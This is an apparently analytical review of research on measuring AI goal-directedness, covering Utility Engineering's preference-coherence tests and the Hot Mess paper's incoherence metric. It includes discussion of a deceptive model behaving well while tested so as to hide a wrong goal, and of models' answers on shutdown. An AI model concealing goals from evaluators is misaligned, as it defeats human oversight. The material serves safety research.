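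They replaced activations in one of three layers at a time, including the layer the maps were decoded from. They tried this on the tokens for the whole grid, on the tokens for only the squares that differed, and on the tokens just before and just after the reasoning. None of these 456 attempts changed the agent's move, but replacing the activations in all layers at once always did. In a control experiment where the right move was the same on both grids, replacing activations never disrupted it.

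The researchers think that the relevant information is spread over many layers, so the rest of the network makes up for a change to one of them. This is plausible, so the negative result doesn't prove that the model ignores its map. The positive result is only weak evidence that the model uses the map, because replacing the activations for the whole grid in every layer is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid. The decoded maps are correlated with the agent's moves, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link.

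Researchers have found stronger evidence of this kind in models trained only on paths through grids. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* reports that a small GPT-2 model trained to predict random walks developed a robust, map-like representation of space, with evidence that included causal interventions. This doesn't show that a general-purpose model such as GPT-OSS-20B forms such a representation when it reads a grid in a prompt.

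### False beliefs and limited capability

Correcting for false beliefs and correcting for limited capability can give very different scores for the same behavior. Suppose a model in Blocksworld measures each block once, gets some of the heights wrong and builds the tower that would be tallest if its measurements were right. Its actions are optimal given its beliefs, so a score based on beliefs would be perfect. Such a score doesn't penalize false beliefs, even those that more careful measurement could have prevented. The model's GD could be well below 1, because it might have measured more carefully if estimating a height had been its only task.

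Conversely, an agent may know where everything is but fail to work out the way. A courier with an accurate map may take a wrong turn where the streets are complicated. Her move is wrong on both the true map and the map in her head, so it still counts as a mistake after correcting for her beliefs. GD would allow for it if a separate test had measured how well she plans routes. In the mazes without loops, more than 60% of the mistakes didn't fit the decoded map. Finding the way through such a maze takes a long search, and the model was working with low reasoning effort. Many of those mistakes could therefore be planning failures, which neither the decoded map nor the shortest-path algorithm can distinguish from a lack of interest in the goal.

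A correction for beliefs can apply to a single move, whereas GD needs a task that divides into subtasks. But the correction requires access to the model's activations and a probe that reads them correctly.

One experiment could address both the planning problem and the doubts about the probe. Researchers could write out a decoded map as an ordinary grid, show it to the model and see which move it chooses. This would replace the shortest-path algorithm, which always finds an optimal path, with the model's own planning. If the map captured the belief behind a mistake, the model should usually repeat the move, and do so more often than with maps that have the same number of errors in random places.

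## Consistency of a model's stated preferences

Coherence is easy to test in a language model because the model will answer thousands of questions about which of two things it would prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a large scale in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that value systems have emerged in language models and are more coherent in more capable models. The researchers didn't give the models a goal, so if these preferences are goals at all, they are intrinsic ones.

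### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes. In some, the model receives a kayak or $500,000, or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. Each question presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B". The procedure has four steps:

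1. Ask about a pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and record how often the model chooses each outcome.
2. Fit a utility function to all the pairs so far.
3. Choose new pairs, favoring outcomes that have similar utilities or few comparisons, and fit the function again.
4. Check the final function against randomly chosen pairs that played no part in the fitting.

There are 124,750 possible pairs, and the procedure uses 8,965 of them, or about 7%.

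The utility function has to allow for a model that doesn't always give the same answer. Mazeika and colleagues use a *random utility model* named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. The fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

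Suppose the only outcomes are a mug, a kayak and a horse, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. A model with consistent preferences might choose the kayak over the mug 15 times out of 20, the horse over the kayak 15 times, and the horse over the mug 18 times. Means of 0 for the mug, 0.67 for the kayak and 1.35 for the horse predict frequencies of 75%, 75% and 91%, very close to the observed 75%, 75% and 90%.

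Suppose the model chooses the kayak over the mug, the horse over the kayak, and the mug over the horse, 15 times each. The kayak would need a higher mean than the mug, the horse than the kayak, and the mug than the horse, which is impossible. Any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. The best fit with equal variances gives all three outcomes the same mean and predicts 50% for every pair, although the language model's choices were not close to 50% for any pair.

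### How the scores changed with capability

Mazeika and colleagues describe tests on 23 models, though an appendix to their preprint lists 33. They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

| Test | What they measured | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function | Accuracy in predicting choices on new pairs | 0.76 |
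| Lotteries with stated odds | Error in the expected-utility formula | −0.87 |
| Lotteries with unstated odds | The same error | −0.68 |
| Means and ends | Error in explaining a state's utility by what it leads to | −0.56 |
| Free-text answers | Share of answers that name the option with the highest utility | 0.87 |

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on new pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. GPT-4o's average confidence, which is how often it gave its more frequent answer to a pair, was 90.3%, compared with 58.7% for the random model. The random model's average confidence is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. On average, the more frequent side comes up 58.8% of the time.

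The probability of a preference cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models. If each choice between two outcomes were a coin toss, the probability would be 25%, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles.

These correlations come from models released by the end of 2024, many of which are different sizes of models from the same few families. They show that consistency rose with capability in that group, but they don't show which part of a larger model's training made it more consistent.

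### Lotteries, promotions and delayed money

Mazeika and colleagues compare two utilities for a lottery such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimate the first by asking the model to compare the lottery with other outcomes, and calculate the second by averaging the utilities of the lottery's possible results. If $100 has a utility of 0.6 and $0 has a utility of −0.8, the lottery should have a utility of −0.1. They also use uncertain events without stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028. The utility of that event should be close to an average over the possible candidates.

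This test is stricter than coherence requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that a coherent agent has some utility scale on which a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The scale here is estimated from how often a model gives each answer, and a coherent agent's answer frequencies need not follow the scale in the theorem. The small errors of capable models are therefore more impressive than satisfying the axioms alone would be.

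The test of means and ends uses 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of a promotion and a 30% chance of burning out. Otherwise his chance of promotion is 20%. If the model values only the final outcomes, and a promotion is worth 1 and the other outcomes 0, working hard should have a value of 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. This kind of calculation fitted the utilities of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the fit was poor at every level of capability. They take this as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end. That conclusion follows if the models weren't given the new odds, because the poor fit shows that a good fit isn't automatic. If the prompts included the new odds, the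 models failed to adapt to them, as a rat acting out of habit would.

One result from Mazeika and colleagues is some evidence against coherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum in 1 to 60 months, and found that more capable models discounted the future *hyperbolically*, as people tend to. For example, a model might divide each sum by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the delay in months. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, because the larger sum is worth only $938 to it. If both payments were two years further away, they would be worth $294 and $375, so it would prefer to wait for the $1,500. Two years later its preference would reverse, so someone could charge it to switch to the $1,500 and then charge it again to switch back. An exponential discounter never reverses its choice like this, but exponential curves fitted the models' answers worse. Mazeika and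 colleagues interpret the result as a sign that models give considerable weight to the future. One of the two payments was always immediate, so they didn't test for reversals.

### Order and indifference

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference in a forced choice by always answering "A". Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "B" in such cases. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict choices on new pairs much better.

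The car example is persuasive because the bias appears only where the two options are about equally attractive. But averaging would also make a pure habit look like indifference. A model that always answered "A", regardless of the options, would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Its low confidence score would reveal the habit, but the fit alone can't show whether a model values the options equally, has no view, or wouldn't choose. Adding a third answer, "no preference", would test whether the bias reflects indifference. If it does, models should use that answer for the pairs on which they now favor one letter, and seldom for the others.

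### Changes of wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed the same when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions, introduced typing errors, rephrased them, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed them after long passages of software engineering text. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

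A correlation can stay high while the sizes of the preferences change a great deal, and the paper's most quoted result depends on those sizes. It concerns *exchange rates*. The researchers fit the utility of saving N people from a country with the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b

and look for the numbers of people from two countries that have equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If both countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With an a of 0.2, a difference of only 0.46 is enough for a rate of ten to one, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. A change of wording that barely affected the ranking of 500 outcomes could therefore remove most of the disparity.

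One reader who reran the experiment found such a change. In the original question, the model chooses between saving some people from one group and saving some from another, and isn't told what happens to the people it doesn't choose. The reader added to each option that the other group dies. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should be expected to differ, and that letting models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

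The reply is fair, but it changes what the original numbers mean. If an option is news, its utility includes everything the news implies about the rest of the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in the later version of their paper, where they note that each model's answers depend on its own assumptions about the current state of the world. If a model's answers assume that cancer has already been cured, it may assign little utility to news of a cure.

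*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes the original checks as changes of form and argues that a model's deployment context reshapes its preferences. Some of the strongest evidence for this is in *Utility Engineering*. To compare models with politicians, the researchers had a language model answer as various American politicians by putting an instruction such as "You are Joe Biden" before each question. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. One network can evidently produce several very different utility functions depending on a short instruction, so the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues attribute to a model are those of its default character.

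### What a consistent ranking rules out

Mazeika and colleagues avoid Shah's objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function by fixing the list of outcomes in advance. For example, receiving a kayak must have the same utility whichever outcome they pair it with and whichever letter they label it with.

The more outcomes a consistency test includes, the harder it is for a model to pass by chance. With three outcomes, six of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices are rankings, so passing means little. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵ patterns, of which only 3,628,800 are rankings, or about one in 9.7 million. With 500 outcomes, a model has practically no chance of passing by accident.

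A model's stated preferences could still be consistent for reasons unrelated to wanting anything. A model that always picked the description that comes first in the alphabet would have a perfect ranking. The translated questions would reveal that rule, but some other explanations are harder to rule out. Suppose someone asked a model which of two cities has more inhabitants, for thousands of pairs. A capable model's answers would contain almost no cycles, could be predicted from one number per city, and would stay the same in Arabic or Korean. Weaker models would do worse on these measures. These results would not show that the capable model wants cities to be large.

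A model might answer questions about kayaks and poverty in the same way, by estimating what a typical person or a well-behaved assistant would say. This would also explain why the utilities of different models became more alike as capability rose. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data causes this convergence, but they reject the idea that the models are only repeating biases from that data, because the preferences are so structured. Structure alone does not rule that idea out, since estimates of population are structured too.

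They also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with one billion parameters, but nearly as well as the directly fitted utilities on one with 70 billion. This shows that the larger model represents something like how good an outcome is. The probes are evidence about internal representations, which Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat separately from dispositions to act when asking whether a language model has beliefs and desires.

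MEG is zero for any goal a policy can't influence, so it separates ranking outcomes from pursuing them. Answering "A" or "B" has no effect on global poverty, so even if a model consistently prefers less poverty, its answers alone are not evidence, in MEG's sense, that it is directed at reducing poverty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly recommends using tests of this kind as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

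### Do models act on their preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues tested behavior with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking isn't an artifact of the A-or-B format, but the fire was hypothetical, and naming a painting to save is still stating a preference.

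"Utility Engineering" also reports an experiment that deliberately changed a model's preferences, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to answer the paired questions as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its free-text answers matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterward. If the training changed many of the top-ranked options, the free-text answers must have changed with them to some extent, but if most of those options stayed the same, the 30.0% figure shows very little about whether free-text answers follow a change in preferences.

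Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from people's choices when those choices have consequences. Researchers don't agree on how to apply this distinction to language models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts a model's answers to general questions as stated preferences and its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios as revealed ones. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), several recent studies have turned to such scenarios because stated preferences often diverge from behavior. But a model still faces no consequences for its decisions in an imaginary scenario.

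*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. The researchers first estimate each model's ranking in the usual way. They then write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they promise an outcome near the top or the bottom of that ranking if the model succeeds at the task. Other language models judge the results without being told which prompt produced them. The highly ranked outcomes didn't lead to better work.

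A null result like this could mean that extra effort doesn't help on the chosen tasks. *do llms have desires*, which appears to describe the same experiment, says the researchers addressed this by looking for tasks on which models did better when simply told to make an absolute best effort. The instruction had no effect on GPQA, AIME 2024 or LiveCodeBench, which are standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. It did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, so the researchers used those four tasks. Models could therefore do better on these tasks when instructed to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't improve their results.

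This is the most direct evidence against interpreting the fitted utilities as goals. But a model may not believe that a good translation will reduce poverty, and an agent that doubts the promise has no reason to work for it. The finding would be more informative if the models could see that their earlier successes had brought about the promised outcomes.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoids doubtful promises by making the model perform the task it chooses. In tests of 20 models from ten providers, all of the models had similar preferences over questions and over occupational tasks. This supports the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found, using choices that have a consequence, although the consequence is only which task the model does next. Such choices can reveal a real preference between tasks without showing whether the model cares about what the tasks accomplish.

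Another difficulty is that a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for both its decisions and its probabilities, then find the weights on each kind of error that best explain the decisions given the probabilities. Suppose a model recommends a medical test whenever it puts the chance of disease above 20%. At exactly 20%, testing and not testing must be equally bad in expectation, so 0.8 times the weight on a needless test equals 0.2 times the weight on a missed disease. The model is therefore treating a missed disease as four times as bad as a needless test. If its threshold is 20% for one patient and 60% for a similar one, no single pair of weights explains its decisions. Taking beliefs from the model's own reports is much simpler than decoding them from activations, as Arghal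 and colleagues had to, but it works only if the probabilities a model reports are the ones it uses.

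## Errors that vary from run to run

More capable models state more consistent preferences, but they may still fail in inconsistent ways. A model that pursues the wrong goal should make much the same mistake whenever it faces the same situation, while one that doesn't steadily pursue any goal should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks to find out which kind of failure is more common.

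### The hot mess theory

The question comes from an essay by one of the paper's authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He thought many fears about superintelligent AI assume it will also be "supercoherent", pursuing a goal more consistently than any person or institution does. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they often undermine their own plans. He therefore proposed the opposite, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

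He tested this with an informal survey of 14 acquaintances, who all had or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the six to consider how well one could explain the entity's behavior as optimizing a single fixed utility function, how well the behavior matched a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

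In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which he called a pilot, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike. Participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested a less interesting explanation for the result, which is that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

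Readers on the forum LessWrong, discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, made a similar criticism. They thought the participants had judged how simply each thing could be described, not how well it pursued goals. An oak tree seems coherent because its behavior is simple, but a thirsty oak in a box won't pull a lever to get water. The reader who gave this example also suspected a selection effect among the organizations. An organization can become well known because it is intelligent or because it is well coordinated, and people rarely list one that is neither. Intelligence and coordination could then be negatively related on the list even if they are unrelated in general.

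Another reader criticized the conclusion that incoherent AI is less dangerous, using a parody in which amoebas reassure themselves that humans are too incoherent to harm them. Humans routinely kill amoebas with bleach and soap, often without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this objection, writing that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent is still five times as effective as before.

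### Bias, variance and the incoherence score

In statistics, one can split a squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their own average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, with both sums running over all the questions in a test:

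incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and two models answer it four times each.

1. The first model answers 13 every time. Its average is 13, so its bias² is 3² = 9. Its variance is 0, and so is its incoherence.
2. The second model answers 8, 10, 12 and 14. Its average is 11, so its bias² is 1. Its answers lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from that average, so its variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Its total error is 6 and its incoherence is 5/6, or 0.83.

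For multiple-choice questions, one can treat each answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option. If D is right, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1). An answer of A is (1, 0, 0, 0), and its squared distance from the target is 2. The table applies the same calculation to four imaginary models.

| Answers over many runs (D is right) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
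| A, B and C equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| D nine times in ten, otherwise A | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last model has the highest score, although it makes the same mistake every time it is wrong. This is because incoherence measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary, including switches between right and wrong answers, not whether its mistakes resemble one another. A model that sabotaged one run in ten, always in the same way, would also score 0.9.

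The paper's main multiple-choice results replace the squared error with a logarithmic error, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. With this error, and the small constant that Hägele and colleagues add to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, a model that picks all four letters equally often scores about 0.93 instead of 0.5. They found similar trends with both versions, so the trends are more trustworthy than any single value.

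### Longer reasoning, more variation

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question or task in the experiments with existing language models.

| Setting | Main models | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3 | Too little probability on the right choice |
| MMLU, general knowledge questions | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 | The same |
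| SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming tasks | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | Unit tests that the model's code fails |
| Questions about AI safety, such as shutdown | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | Departures from the answer labeled as aligned |
| Imitating an optimizer | Small models trained for the purpose | Distance from the minimum of a function |

They sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned on average and calculated incoherence for each group. Incoherence rose with length in all the main settings. On GPQA, the rise was almost identical for every size of Qwen3 tested, although the larger models answered more questions correctly. On SWE-bench, where length meant the number of actions, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest but rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. The paper presents these scores in graphs, without a table of values.

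The safety questions gave noisier results. Hägele and colleagues left out the multiple-choice sets that showed no noticeable trend, so the published graphs probably make the pattern look more general than it was. For some questions, they also removed the answer options and converted the models' free-text answers into numerical vectors that represent meaning. With a few exceptions, these vectors varied more when the reasoning was longer. This format had no single correct answer, so the researchers could measure variance but not the share of error it caused.

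Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain much of the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. One reader of a critical post about the paper called the result trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes but there is no reason to expect them to make a consistent wrong goal more common. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

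*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this second result. A short argument may make only one or two of the options seem plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. *FoE* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, suggests that once a model has made an error, it reuses the wrong value or assumption in later steps, which causes more errors. Two attempts that begin with different errors could therefore end very differently. Neither explanation requires the model's goal to change.

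Larger reasoning budgets, which users can set, slightly reduced incoherence on GPQA for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. As expected, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.5, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.125 and the incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging doesn't change the model or any goals it may have, so the incoherence score depends partly on how people use the model.

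### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest Qwen3 model in their study, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on the easiest questions. They tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 mostly followed the same pattern, but Llama 3's incoherence didn't rise with model size on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

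Higher incoherence on hard questions may just mean that models are improving. Suppose a small model always answers A, a medium one answers A and D equally often, and a large one always answers D, which is correct. Incoherence is 0 for the small model and 0.5 for the medium one, even though the medium model is better. The large model makes no error, so the question doesn't affect its incoherence score. Hägele and colleagues note that incoherence can rise because a model's bias is falling.

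Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the pattern on easy questions. The calculations assume that every key is right. If a key is wrong, a strong model will keep giving the same answer and be marked wrong each time, which counts as bias. As models improve, such questions make up more of their remaining errors, which lowers their measured incoherence.

In the optimizer experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. Variance here measures how widely the end points scatter when a model starts from 4,096 different positions. Repeated runs from the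 same position don't add to it, because these models always make the same move from the same position.

RobertM's forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that this experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent AI. The small models missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different target. He also notes that Gemma 3's incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of three settings, the survey and the optimizer experiment, show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and incoherence. But those two settings are the least relevant, since the survey records people's impressions and the optimizer experiment uses tiny models. The tests on real language models support only the weaker claim that larger models aren't always more consistent in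 their errors.

### Lack of a goal, or uncertainty?

On knowledge questions, neither variance nor bias in the answers reveals much about goals. A student who wants to pass an exam may guess differently each time she sees a question she can't answer, because she is uncertain, even though her goal stays the same. A student who always gives the same wrong date for a battle has a false belief rather than a wrong goal.

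Hägele and colleagues partly addressed uncertainty by asking Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini for the probability that each option was correct. Suppose a model thinks D has a 40% chance of being right and the other three options 20% each. If it reports these probabilities every time, its variance is 0, and so is its incoherence. If it has to pick one letter and picks each with those probabilities, its incoherence is 0.6 by the squared-error formula. The trends were similar in both formats, so being forced to choose doesn't explain them. The models' beliefs about the answer seem to have changed from run to run, which is different from a change of goal.

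The safety questions are more relevant, because their answers are supposed to reflect what a model wants. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest. The switching suggests that the model had no settled preference about disconnection, at least in the form the question tested. But the model might also have been indifferent, which a forced choice can't distinguish from having no settled preference.

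*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the score combines failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction in a long text, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the failure disappears, the model had lost track of a goal it would otherwise have pursued. It predicts that repeating the instruction would fix most failures in long tasks, but its author hasn't run the test.

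### Varying the means

An agent can also vary its actions while keeping the same goal. Suppose a courier steals every parcel and takes it to her own house by a different route each day. Most of her error may be variance if an observer scores her route, but all of it is bias if he scores her destination. Among the tests in the paper, SWE-bench comes closest to scoring the destination, because a model can write different code each time without adding variance as long as the code passes and fails the same tests. Comparing free-text answers by their vectors is closer to scoring the route, because two refusals for different reasons count as different answers.

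Sometimes the best way to reach a goal is to act at random. One commenter on RobertM's post gave the example of games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but her moves would show high variance if measured against a fixed target. This problem doesn't affect exam questions with one correct answer, but it would matter in negotiations or cybersecurity, where an opponent can adapt. Scoring whether the player wins over many games would be fairer than scoring her moves.

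A co-author of the paper replied to RobertM that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. The co-author also pointed out that the study hadn't measured how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run fit together. The second omission matters for goal-directedness because a model might choose a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it very effectively until the run ends. Such a model would have high variance across runs, but each run could be as dangerous as a run by a model with a single fixed goal.

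### Does a share of error measure risk?

Incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much consistent error a model makes. Suppose one model has a total error of 0.2 and an incoherence of 0.9, and another has a total error of 0.02 and an incoherence of 0.5. Their bias² values are 0.02 and 0.01. The second model looks more like a consistent pursuer of the wrong goal, but it has half as much consistent error. The formula also gives a wrong exam answer the same weight whatever its consequences, while the risk from an AI system depends on how much damage its errors can do.

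RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better position, because the model's unintended goals wouldn't be consistent between copies or over time. He also argues that AI companies are already working hard to reduce total error, so it is worth asking what the remaining failures will look like. The incoherence ratio can reasonably inform a choice between research on accidents and research on wrong goals, provided the tests can detect wrong goals.

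That condition is doubtful for deceptive models. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome that nobody wanted. RobertM worries that such a model would behave well while people were testing it. Its only errors would then be ordinary mistakes, which might vary a lot. The model would appear incoherent and harmless until it had a chance to act on its goal.

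Bias can come from a model's failure to learn its training objective or from a flaw in the objective itself. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another gap here, since they believe flawed objectives played no meaningful part in their tasks. They worry that where the objective is flawed, the bias from that flaw will eventually dominate, because better training reduces the other errors but not this one. Their prediction of "industrial accidents" therefore applies mainly to goals that nobody trained a model to have. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Sohl-Dickstein later apologized for parts of the post, which he called sloppy, and the researchers revised it.

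David Johnston gave the clearest argument for the paper's relevance when he defended it in the comments on RobertM's post. One influential theory holds that a system's general capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goal will. If so, the system should fail consistently, because it can find the best way to reach its wrong goal and has little reason to act at random. Failures that vary from run to run are therefore some evidence against the theory. Johnston still thought the results were extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming.

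Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on models released in 2026. The newest models in the paper came out in spring 2025. Developers have since spent another year training models on long tasks, which could have changed how the models' errors vary. Hägele and colleagues published their code and data, so repeating the experiments should be fairly easy. A repetition could include a model deliberately trained to pursue a known wrong goal. If that model's incoherence was no lower than an ordinary model's, high incoherence would be little evidence that a model has no such goal.

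## Which earlier intuitions the measures keep and which they drop

MEG, GD, optimization power and incoherence all produce a number for something as simple as a mouse looking for cheese. Calculating all four for the same mice shows where they disagree and why.

### Four mice

The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Each mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. It scores +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The table is an original calculation from the published formulas, since no paper seems to compare the measures this way.

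| Mouse | MEG for cheese (nats) | GD | Mean optimization power (bits) | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 (1 if its sense of smell allows only 80%) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These are the steps for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time:

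1. MEG is ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.19 nats, the figure that MacDermott and colleagues give for the same mouse.
2. Its average return is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a random mouse averages 0. If it could always find the cheese, its capabilities would allow a return of 1, so GD is 0.6 / 1. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, they allow 0.6, and GD is 1.
3. Getting the cheese is the better of two outcomes, which is worth log₂(2/1) = 1 bit. Missing it is worth log₂(2/2) = 0 bits. The average is 0.8.
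4. The target is +1 and the mouse averages 0.6, so bias² is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. Incoherence is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8.

MEG and GD disagree most about the mouse that always moves away from the cheese. Its MEG is the maximum because the cheese utility function, with a negative β, predicts every move. Its GD is the minimum because no mouse could collect less cheese. The signed version of MEG would give this mouse −0.69 and remove most of the disagreement.

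Optimization power is never negative, so the same mouse scores 0 bits, less than the random mouse. Random behavior scores above 0 on average because it sometimes reaches good outcomes by luck. For example, a courier who chooses at random among 1,024 routes, strictly ranked from best to worst, averages about 1.44 bits.

The mouse that always turns left gets the cheese as often as the random mouse, so MEG, GD and optimization power give both the same score, since in this example they depend only on how often a mouse gets the cheese. Incoherence separates the two because Hägele and colleagues calculate variance for each question, which here means for each position of the cheese. The mouse that always turns left has zero variance for both positions. If an observer pooled the trials without recording where the cheese was, that mouse's incoherence would be 0.5, the same as the random mouse's.

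The mouse that usually finds the cheese is the most incoherent, which may seem odd. For any mouse that goes toward the cheese with the same probability p on both sides, the total error is 4(1 − p) and bias² is 4(1 − p)², so incoherence is exactly p. A mouse that improves from 80% to 99% therefore becomes more incoherent, and for one that never misses, incoherence is undefined because the total error is zero. Mean optimization power also equals p, so both scores in the top row are 0.8, although optimization power reflects how often the mouse succeeds and incoherence reflects how scattered its failures are.

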